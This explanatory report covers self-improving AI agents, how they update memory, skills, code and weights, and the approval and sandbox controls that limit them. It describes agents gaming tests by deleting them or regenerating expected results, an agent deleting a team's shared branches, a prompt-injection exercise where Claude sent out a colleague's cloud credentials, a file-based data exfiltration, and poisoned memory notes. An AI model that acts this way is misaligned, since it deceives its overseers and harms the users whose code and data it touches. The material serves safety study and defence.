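# Self-improving AI agents and how far they are trusted to act unsupervised

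## What self-improving agents are and what acting unsupervised means

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. It acts, looks at the result and chooses its next step, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer for a person to act on. Self-improving agents also keep what they learn. After a task, such an agent may save a note, write a script for later use or, more rarely, generate data to retrain its model, and its next run starts from the changed version. While developers were building these agents, users were also letting agents of all kinds work for longer and individually checking fewer of their actions.

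People usually let an agent act alone because of how it behaved before, but an agent that has since rewritten part of itself may behave differently. It is hard to establish how much this matters in practice, because most figures on unsupervised work combine agents that update themselves with agents that do not.

### Model, scaffold and agent

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a neural network whose numerical weights, set in training, determine what text it produces from the text it receives. A model on its own keeps nothing from one request to the next, so developers add a scaffold, which is the rest of the agent. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools, skills (saved procedures for later use) and the control code that calls the model, carries out its tool requests and determines when to stop. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness".

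In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. Two companies can run the same weights and still have different agents if only one of their scaffolds includes a tool for deleting files.

### Changes that last and changes that do not

Suppose a coding agent runs a program's tests and they fail because it has loaded the wrong version of a library. It reads the error message, switches versions, and the tests pass. The agent has corrected itself within one run, but what it learned is stored only in its working state, which the system normally discards when the task ends, so the next day it loads the wrong version again. However well it recovers from errors, this agent is static because its model and scaffold change only when people change them.

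Now suppose the agent writes the correct version into a notes file that its control code loads at the start of every session. This is a persistent update, a change that carries over to later runs. In the formalism of Ren and colleagues, an update rule takes the agent's configuration and a signal from the agent's own activity, such as a test result or a critique it wrote of its own work, and returns a new configuration. The rule can alter Σ or θ. Altering Σ is fast and fairly easy to undo, while altering θ takes more resources and changes behaviour more broadly.

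*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for calling an agent self-evolving, which means much the same as self-improving. The agent's changes must come from its own experience, they must have a lasting effect on how it acts, and the agent must do some of the exploring or reflecting on its own initiative. Replacing an agent's model with a new one that a company trained on data its engineers chose does not make the agent self-improving.

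Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their survey applies its own test loosely. It includes Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer to the current task, which would count as correction within a run in the library example above. They prefer a spectrum to a cut-off because the field is young, and they describe full self-evolution without people as an aspiration, not the norm. When a paper uses the phrase "self-evolving agent", readers should therefore check whether anything carries over to the next task.

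An update is not always an improvement, so the neutral term "self-updating" is better when nobody has shown a gain. For example, an agent trying to make tests pass might delete a failing test. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure through a shortcut that defeats the measure's purpose. If the agent then saves the trick as a skill, it carries over to every later run. Researchers call harmful change caused by an agent's own updates "misevolution".

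### An improved agent or a new model

Company statements and news reports often use "self-improvement" for something much larger, in which AI designs and builds its own successor and each generation is better able to build the next. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can do this fully autonomously. It says that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that, as the company pictures it, each version of Claude would build the next without human involvement.

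CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the idea of self-improving AI to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Today's agents adopt changes without such proof, on the weaker evidence that a score went up or a task succeeded.

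An agent that adds a debugging tip to its notes still runs on the same model. Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning to choose the right tool. Building a successor, by contrast, means deciding which experiments to run, training a new model and judging the result. The two overlap somewhat, since an agent can edit the instructions it uses to edit itself, which is recursive in a small way. Agents also help people build the next model. CSET found that some observers see this as the first stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools used in work that humans direct.

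If an agent scores higher on a benchmark because it keeps better notes, that does not show it could train its successor. Likewise, agents may write most of a laboratory's code without updating themselves.

### From 2023 to 2026

Most agents of 2023 followed a prompt through a chain of model and tool calls and kept no memory of it afterwards. Some experiments from the same period added lasting memory. In Reflexion, an agent wrote criticisms of its failed attempts to use in the next one, and Voyager built up a library of skills as it played Minecraft. By 2025 developers could add memory as a component, such as Mem0, which extracts facts from conversations and decides whether to add, merge or delete them. Practice inside companies changed more slowly at first. Anthropic recounts that its staff used early chatbots for short snippets of code, which they pasted in by hand. By its account, coding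 agents began to edit whole files in 2025, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), a September report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described agents at Anthropic that keep their identities when the company upgrades the underlying model.

### Four questions about autonomy

"Autonomy" has several meanings in philosophy and robotics. This report uses it to mean what *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) calls decision autonomy, the ability of an AI system to carry out decisions without human oversight. That definition is still too coarse to be much use for deciding what to allow, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

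- How long does the agent work before it stops? A turn is the stretch of work between an agent's start and its next stop, whether it finishes, asks a question or a person interrupts it. This is clock time, and it differs from the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The gap can be wide. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude spent about two hours tracing a fault that would normally have taken two to three days of work.
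- Which actions need a person's approval? Some agents ask before every command. Others run on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without a person approving each action. Other checks can remain when approvals go. A real-time monitor examines actions as they happen and can block them, while after-the-fact review, by software or people, goes through the records of finished work.
- What can its actions reach? A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits this. The same mistaken delete command destroys a scratch copy inside a sandbox and a customer database outside one.
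- Who approves changes to the agent itself? An update gate is the set of tests or the sign-off that a persistent update must pass before later runs use it. An agent may have no gate at all, in which case a note takes effect as soon as the agent writes it.

An agent can rank high on one of these and low on another. Among ten applications that Cihon and colleagues rated, GPT-Academic could run arbitrary code with access to both the internet and the machine it was installed on, but it consulted its user at every step. AutoTx never consulted its user, but it had only tools that its developers had configured in advance, and it ran inside a container, a common form of sandbox. Calling either one "more autonomous" would hide these differences, which are what the person in charge of it most needs to know.

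### Scoring the control code

Cihon and colleagues made those ratings by reading source code, without running the agents. All ten applications use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and much of what an AutoGen agent may do depends on a few settings. One determines whether the agent asks for human input always, only at termination, or never. Others determine whether it can execute code, whether that code runs in a container, and how many rounds of messages the agents may exchange. Cihon and colleagues sorted the settings into five attributes and gave each attribute a lower, middle or higher level of autonomy. Two attributes concern impact, and they cover the actions available to the agents and the environment those actions affect. The other three concern oversight, and they cover how the developer orchestrates the agents' interactions, how far a human stays involved, and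 how well anyone can observe what the agents are doing.

Eight of the ten applications reached the highest level for actions, and seven never consulted the user. Three researchers scored the applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human involvement (0.65) and poor for actions (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools that a check of AutoGen's settings will miss.

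The method is cheap and safe because it doesn't require running a risky agent to find out how much freedom it has. It could also cover thousands of open-source projects. The pilot suggests why that might be worth doing. Most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, which gives whoever writes the defaults a good deal of influence. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the container.

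The score also has weaknesses. An agent that talks to its user may direct many sub-agents that don't, and a rater who finds a human in the loop can overlook them. The score also treats all approvals alike, whether the agent asks before each mouse click or only after several searches have failed. The study does not address a further problem with scoring self-improving agents. None of the five attributes covers who approves changes to the agent, and an agent that can edit its own control code can make its earlier score out of date.

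### Scales by human role and share of work

The more familiar way to grade autonomy is a scale of levels, like the one used for self-driving cars. Cihon and colleagues compare several of the many that exist. One, by Simmler and Frischknecht, runs from a human who decides with AI advice, through a human who approves or may veto each action, to an AI that acts independently. Another, based on work by the evaluation group METR, goes by length of task, from a few minutes up to a week or a month. Because these scales measure different things, "level 4" on one has no fixed relation to "level 4" on the other.

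Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, gives software engineers a six-step ladder of agent autonomy but argues against relying on it. The first step is an agent that only makes suggestions, and the last is a manager agent that dispatches other agents and calls on a person only for exceptions. Osmani objects that any such ladder mixes how much one agent may do on its own with how many agents are running. He also thinks the level of autonomy should depend on the available checks. For example, rewriting a payment system with strong tests and a clean way to undo the work can justify more autonomy than automating documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

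A different kind of scale grades the work instead of the agent. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and development and rates each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI automates. It is named after O*NET, the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI wanted a more direct sign of how close AI is to doing AI research than computing power or benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports on the company's own research using Epoch AI's levels, written AL0 to AL5, as 吕 notes.

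The table applies the scale to one job, repairing a data pipeline that failed overnight. The AL4 case is Anthropic's example, and the other rows are illustrations built around it.

| Level | AI's part in the task | Repairing the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | An engineer reads the logs and writes the fix by hand. |
| AL1 | Marginal: an occasional convenience | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error code means, then works as before. |
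| AL2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task | AI drafts one function; the engineer finds the fault and reviews every line. |
| AL3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | AI searches the logs and writes most of the code; the engineer picks the likely cause and joins the pieces. |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request | The engineer hands over the failure report and asks for a fix. AI finds the cause, writes and tests the repair, reruns the pipeline and explains the result; the engineer checks it. |
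| AL5 | Autonomous: works end to end | AI notices the failure, repairs it and puts the pipeline back into service, with nobody asking or approving. |

Once every task has a level, a company can report what share of its work sits at each one and repeat the count months later. The levels rest on judgement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and Anthropic concedes the same about the line between AL3 and AL4, which determines whether AI can be said to "lead" the work. Definitions of the top level also differ. Epoch AI's level 5 allows "little or no human involvement", whereas IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on Anthropic's figures, describes AL5 as operation with no human intervention. A pipeline that someone glances at once a month would therefore qualify only under Epoch AI's wording.

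An automation level also doesn't specify what the AI is permitted to do. The AI that repairs the pipeline at AL4 might work in a sandbox and ask before each command, or it might have the passwords to every system in the company. It might save what it learned about the fault for next time, with or without anyone's approval. The task would count as AL4 in all of these cases.

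## How agents change themselves

An agent goes through roughly the same loop whether it saves a one-line tip or retrains its model. It works on a task and collects feedback, such as a failed test or a user's correction. The agent, or a second program working with it, turns the feedback into a proposed change. An update gate accepts or rejects the proposal, and accepted changes are stored for later runs. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, divides the part after the task into four stages: diagnosing what held the agent back, proposing modifications, evaluating them and integrating the ones that pass. Agents without an update gate skip the evaluation.

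### The update rule

Ren and colleagues, who describe an agent as a pair of weights and scaffold, break the scaffold down further, as Σ = (p, m, T, g). Here p is the prompts and instructions, m is the memory and the rules for using it, T is the set of tools, and g is the remaining control logic, such as safety constraints. They write one round of self-improvement as

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁…Aₜ, E(πₜ; Σₜ, Cₜ))

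The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

- Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ) is the agent's configuration in round t.
- πₜ is the agent's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in a given situation. It depends on both the weights and the scaffold.
- Cₜ is the context the agent works in, such as a set of practice tasks or a stream of user requests.
- E is the running of the agent in that context. It yields a learning signal, which may be a log, a test result, a critique or a finished proposal for an edit. Σₜ appears here separately because the agent may also inspect its own scaffold, for instance to criticise its prompts.
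- U is the update rule, which turns the signal into the next configuration. It can draw on every earlier configuration, so it can also go back to an old one.

A does not include the conversation or half-finished plans of the current task. If U changes only the scaffold, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, and if it changes only the weights, Σₜ₊₁ = Σₜ.

U includes the decision to accept or reject a change but doesn't show it explicitly. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) states the rule for agents that revise a saved skill. Let sₜ be the current skill and s′ a candidate drafted from the latest failures. Then sₜ₊₁ = s′ if the candidate passes the check, and sₜ₊₁ = sₜ otherwise. The formula doesn't specify the check, which differs widely between methods.

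### A right lesson and a wrong one

Suppose an agent has to add a discount field to a shop's order system. It writes the code and runs the tests, and eleven of them fail because the database has no column for discounts. The agent searches the project for a script that updates the database and runs it, and the tests pass. It then adds a line to its notes: "After changing what an order contains, run the database script before the tests." In the notation above, E produced the log, U added a line to m, and θ stayed the same. The next day a user asks for a gift-message field. The control code loads the notes along with the request, so the agent runs the script before the tests, even though its model is no better at programming than it was the day before.

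Now suppose the tests had failed only because the database was still starting up. While looking for the cause, the agent regenerates the files of expected results that the tests compare against. It runs the tests again, and they pass because the database is now ready. The agent credits the wrong step and writes: "Always regenerate the expected results before running the tests." The next day, the control code loads this line just as it would load a good one. The agent now overwrites the expected results with whatever its new code produces, so the tests pass even when the code is wrong. Each pass looks like more proof that the lesson works.

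Piao and colleagues found a similar failure in a real skill for biomedical data tasks, which a method called SkillOpt was revising. The skill included an instruction to create a summary file when a task required one. In its ninth round, SkillOpt changed this to require a summary file for every task. The success rate rose by 5 percentage points on practice tasks but fell by 5 on new ones. An earlier edit in the same run, which added general checks on files, had raised the practice score by only 2.5 points but the score on new tasks by 10, so choosing between the two edits by practice score would have favored the harmful one.

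### Four things an agent can change

| Target | What goes in | What the agent stores | When later runs use it | How a person can read or undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and notes | Corrections, failures, preferences | Text | At the start of a session, or when a search finds it | Open the file and delete the line |
| Skills and tools | Records of good and bad attempts | Procedures, checklists, scripts | When a task calls for them | Read or delete the file, though the effect of one edit is hard to predict |
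| The scaffold's code | Benchmark scores and logs | A new version of the agent's program | In every run | Compare versions and restore an old one; long chains of rewrites are hard to follow |
| Model weights | Examples or scores from the agent's own runs | Changed numbers | In every response | No readable record of what changed; reload an old copy |

### Memory and notes

Memory is the form of self-updating that has most clearly reached ordinary products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries nothing over from the last conversation except what it loads from files. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, people write instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and Claude writes notes for itself in "auto memory", based on corrections and preferences. These notes include build commands and debugging insights. Anthropic says that every session loads the first 200 lines or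 25 kilobytes of them.

Claude treats both kinds of file as context and may not follow them, so a note saying "never edit the billing folder" may not prevent an edit. To block an action even if Claude attempts it, Anthropic tells users to set up a hook that runs before the agent uses a tool. Subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code can start, can keep their own memories, so a careful user may have more than one set of notes to check.

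Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar feature, but it is off by default and was unavailable at launch in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Once a user turns it on, Codex can carry over preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls. OpenAI advises teams to use a separate instructions file or the project's documentation for any rule that must always apply.

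Daniel Vaughan's independent guide *Codex CLI Memories* (2026) describes how Codex's stored files work together. Codex inserts a short summary into its system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and keeps a longer file that it can search. It also stores recaps of individual sessions and a folder of skills. One setting excludes sessions that used web search or outside tools, which is a sensible precaution because a misleading web page could otherwise affect the agent's notes.

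Both products store memories in a form people can inspect. Codex can also build memories from what appears on the user's screen, and OpenAI's *Chronicle* explains that these too are unencrypted text files the user can read, edit or delete. Being able to inspect memories only helps if someone does so. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends keeping such notes in GitHub, a service for storing files and tracking changes to them, so that a person can see each new line and judge whether it was worth saving. It warns against letting long-running sessions "quietly accumulate vague impressions".

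### Skills and tools

A note usually records a fact, while a skill describes how to do something. Ren and colleagues distinguish skills that act on the task, such as a routine for collecting wood in a game, from skills that act on the agent, such as a procedure for rewriting its own prompts. When an agent improves a skill that acts on itself, it also changes how it will improve itself later.

Methods for learning skills differ mainly in how they use past attempts. Among the methods Piao and colleagues tested, SkillGen compares successes with failures, Trace2Skill merges lessons from many attempts, and EvoSkill builds up a folder of skills. People can easily read the resulting files and spot some of their faults. One skill, for example, gave specific column names and an output file as though every spreadsheet task used them.

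The effect of a single edit is harder to predict than how well a finished skill will perform. Piao and colleagues asked a language model to judge skills from their text alone. Its rankings of finished skills matched the test results in 108 of 126 pairs, but it predicted the effects of individual edits poorly. It expected both of the SkillOpt edits described above to do harm. A person reviewing an agent's changes one at a time may face the same difficulty, and would need to run the agent with and without an edit to see its effect.

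Codex, a shipped product, has a skills folder for stored procedures, but this is a smaller step than the repeated practice and revision in these experiments.

### The scaffold's own code

An agent can also rewrite the program that runs it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with coding agents. The system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces the required proof with a test. It began with one simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with frozen weights, that had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each of 80 iterations then produced one new agent.

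1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of offspring lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent programs that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks to see whether it can still edit code, and then on 50 more if it can. An agent that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.

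The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. This turned out to be useful, because the best agent descended from two such agents. Versions of the system without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse.

The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements were ordinary engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or trying several solutions and having a model choose among them. One run took about two weeks.

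The 50% figure comes from tasks that were also used to select the winning agent, so it probably overstates that agent's ability somewhat. The transfer tests are better evidence. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages not used in its search, against 14.2% for the starting agent. An agent that evolved on Polyglot reached 24.5% on SWE-bench, a much smaller gain over the original 20%. The new scaffold also worked with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

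### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that as an agent gets better at coding, it should also get better at editing its own code. Getting better at reviewing research papers does not help an agent do this. The system also uses a fixed, hand-designed procedure to decide what each agent should change next.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit that procedure. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including the meta agent itself. In the main experiments, people still decided how the system chose parents and scored results.

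One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper. Over five runs, the median score on new papers rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing human-designed reviewing agent. The starting score is misleading because the first agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. Runs in which the meta agent could not change are a better comparison, and their median stayed at 0. The older Darwin Gödel Machine reached 0.59 after researchers adapted it to the task by hand, and the difference from 0.71 was not statistically significant. Hyperagents may therefore reduce human engineering work more than they raise the final score.

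The meta agents also built tools for their own use, including a program to track scores across generations and a memory for conclusions. In one memory entry, an agent noted that generation 55 had the best accuracy but rejected too many papers, and proposed combining that generation's critical reasoning with the better balance of generation 64.

Code-rewriting agents of this kind remain research systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not use their evolved agents on real software projects. Weco AI has tried something similar with an agent that does machine-learning research, but *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's staff developed its production agent over two years. The evolved agents are complex, and it is unclear which of their parts matter. One had acquired a rule to keep it from picking results that scored high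 by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule over the test runs, they found that it had not changed any choices.

### Model weights

To change its weights, an agent has to produce material for training. It might supply worked examples, judge its own answers or collect rewards from an environment, and a training procedure then uses this material to adjust the weights. Reloading an old copy of the weights undoes the change, but also discards anything useful the model learned in the same training.

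STaR, a 2022 method, shows the basic process with a language model that has no tools. The model works through problems with known answers and writes out its reasoning. A program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. Training on that reasoning adjusts the model's weights, and the improved model produces the next batch. The program checks only the answers, so it can keep faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

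Where no answer key exists, the model may have to judge its own outputs, which is riskier. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy against hidden answers did not change. The memory features of Claude Code and Codex avoid this particular problem because they only store text for the same model to read.

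### How much agents gain

An agent that scores higher after updating itself may have learned something general. It may also have fitted itself to its practice tasks, used more computing power or been lucky.

Piao and colleagues tested for the first of these problems by holding back a set of tasks until each method had produced its final skill. They ran five self-evolving methods, and a sixth that writes a skill once and never revises it, on six benchmarks with the same model and agent. Of the 36 resulting skills, 21 improved performance on the practice tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same kind, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. With 10 of the 36 skills, the agent did worse on new tasks than with no skill.

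As a remedy, Piao and colleagues' agent keeps only a general guide to writing skills. It writes a new skill for each task and discards it afterwards. This method scored highest on all six benchmarks, beating the best existing method by 4.3 to 22.5 points. However, their agent could also check its work and retry once, which the others could not, so some of the advantage may come from the second attempt.

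Memory has also improved performance on new tasks. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) reports an early test on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. Giving a GPT-4.1 agent guidelines learned from earlier tasks raised the share of new tasks it completed from 69.6% to 73.2%. On a stricter measure, which requires success on every version of a task, the share rose from 50% to 64.3%. The agent and its reasoning loop were the same with and without the guidelines, so the test isolates the effect of memory well.

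Agents gain less from experience as new tasks become less like the ones they practised on. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compared nine ways of learning from experience with a baseline that learns nothing. Seven beat the baseline on tasks similar to the practice tasks, but five of the nine fell below it on tasks that required transfer. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) tested agents with frozen weights on chess, Go and Hex. Some improved a lot in games they had not practised on, while others hardly improved, and the gains often carried over only partly to harder settings.

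Weco AI's experiment is one of the more carefully controlled for computing power. Its system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrote a research agent's code and gave every version the same dollar budget per task, which covered both using the model and running its solutions. The agent saw one set of scores while it worked, and the system used a hidden set to decide which rewrites to keep. It accepted seven of the 99 rewrites it proposed over eight days. The final agent matched or beat the company's human-built agent on four benchmarks that weren't used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the original tasks. The new agent improved partly by saving money, since it sent the model a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history.

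The seven accepted rewrites would not be convincing by themselves. Chen and colleagues calculate what happens when a loop tests 99 changes that make no difference, accepting any that scores higher than the best so far. If the errors in the scores are random and independent, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest yet, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The loop will therefore accept 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, useless changes on average, and its recorded score will rise each time. Two further AIDE² runs accepted two and four rewrites. Luck could explain much of these counts, so most of the evidence for improvement comes from the four outside benchmarks.

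Many studies lack such checks. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, with an AI assistant doing the first reading. By their count, 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to select it, 37% compared it with an alternative given an equal budget, and 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and tested the results. The true figures may be lower, because when people checked a random sample, they found properly separate tasks in only 45% and repeated runs in 14%.

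### Whether improvement speeds up

Self-improvement would accelerate if each round made the next more productive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey posted in September, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that existing studies do not establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Later work supports the claim about limited settings and has not overturned the survey's other conclusions.

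A rising score alone cannot show that an agent's method of improvement has gotten better, because the agent changes too. A later improver may look better only because it is working on an agent that is easier to improve. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a swap test, in which an old and a new improver start from identical agents with the same budget. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, four ran this test. The newer improver won in three, and the fourth had mixed results. In one of the three, MetaRSI, which modifies the process for training models, gained 7.2 points with its updated improver and 4.9 with the original.

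Weco AI ran its own swap test. The company's human-built agent had proposed all the rewrites during the main AIDE² run, so Srikanth and colleagues gave that job to one of the evolved agents and compared the two. After three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. They call the result inconclusive and say that further runs would cost too much.

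*Hyperagents* offers stronger evidence that an improver can get better. Chen and colleagues had objected that its transfer experiment moved the task agent along with the meta agent, so neither could be credited with the result. The version dated 3 November 2026 separates them. The researchers used meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics to improve a basic agent for grading mathematics. After 50 iterations, the median gain was 0.62, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. The basic agent again started at 0 because of its answer format, so fixing the format must account for some of the gain.

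The advantage also faded in longer runs. When Zhang and colleagues gave the systems 200 iterations and let the meta agents keep changing, those that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

*The Trinity* (2026) followed a system for agents that work with images and text through four rounds of improvement. The first round brought the largest gains. The next three together added 9.4 points on the training benchmarks and 6.4 on unseen benchmarks.

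## How agents are given permission to act alone, and how its use has grown

What an agent may do alone depends mainly on two controls that people set, its approval settings and its sandbox, however much the agent improves itself. OpenAI's Codex documentation page *Sandbox* describes these as separate controls that work together, and Claude Code also separates them. A user can loosen one and tighten the other, roughly as OpenAI's own staff do with Codex.

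### From approving each action to approving everything

Coding agents offer four main approval settings. The table lists them from least to most freedom, based on OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

| Who approves | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person, action by action | Manual mode: Claude reads files freely but asks before most edits, commands and network requests | Read-only: Codex inspects files but asks before editing or running commands |
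| A list written in advance | "Don't ask" mode: only tools on the list run | "Untrusted" policy: trusted commands run, and Codex asks about the rest |
| A second model | Auto mode: a classifier reviews the riskier actions | Auto-review: a reviewer agent rules on requests to leave the sandbox |
| Nobody | Bypass mode: almost everything runs | Full access: everything runs, with no sandbox |

Other settings fall in between. Claude Code can accept file edits automatically while asking about most commands, or make no edits until the user approves a written plan.

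Suppose a programmer asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work on the programmer's own machine. The agent instead prepares a command that deletes branches from the team's shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case like this from the company's internal incident log. In Manual mode, the programmer sees the command and can refuse it if they notice that it names the server. A list of allowed commands stops the deletion if it covers only test runs, but not if it covers every version-control command. Auto mode should block the command because the request was vague and the deletion is hard to reverse. In bypass mode, the command runs and deletes the branches.

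In auto mode, the classifier reviews shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. Reading and searching go ahead without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, since version control lets the user inspect and undo them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Users can also add rules that allow or forbid particular actions, and a rule forbidding an action holds in every mode, even bypass. Anthropic says the Claude Code program enforces these rules, not the model. So if an agent writes in its notes that deployments need no approval, the note may lead it to attempt one, but can't grant it permission. The rules are stored in settings files, which an agent might try to edit, so auto mode's default list of blocked actions includes changes to the agent's own permissions.

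Claude Code originally asked for permission before every edit, command and network request. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, as it had announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the default now covers interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. People often keep the defaults, as Cihon and colleagues found among AutoGen developers, so a new default can give agents more freedom without anyone having decided to trust them more.

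### Limiting the damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of running an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do, which the company calls the "blast radius". Approvals reduce the chance of failure, while a sandbox limits the damage even if the model, the user and the classifier all make the wrong decision.

An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why the second kind of protection is necessary. A researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on whether the action matched the user's wishes would have found no mismatch. A sandbox that hid the credentials file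 or blocked the outside address would have stopped the theft.

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but gives it no network access unless someone allows it. The agent can do most ordinary work within these limits, so it asks for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

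*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for Codex at OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found another way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to three, a factor of 240, which is close to the paper's overall figure of about 200.

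Those figures depend on how the sandbox is set up, and a tighter one would produce more approval requests. OpenAI restricts its staff to the two sandboxed modes, which rules out full access. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the agent needs approval before contacting unfamiliar internet addresses. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new tool may need its own exception.

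A sandbox can also let data out when it shouldn't. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer kept apart from the real one. The virtual machine could send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Someone outside the company found that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through because Anthropic's address was approved. Anthropic fixed this by checking the session credential on each request as well as the destination.

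If a malicious instruction gets into an agent's saved notes, the agent loads it again at the start of each session, even if every session runs in a fresh sandbox. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

### Why approval prompts wear out

Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

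A high approval rate doesn't prove that people tire of permission requests and stop reading them carefully, because most of the commands were probably harmless. OpenAI's reviewer agent, which doesn't get tired, also approves about 99% of the requests it sees. Stronger evidence is that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject plans because they prefer another approach, not because they read them more carefully.

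An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

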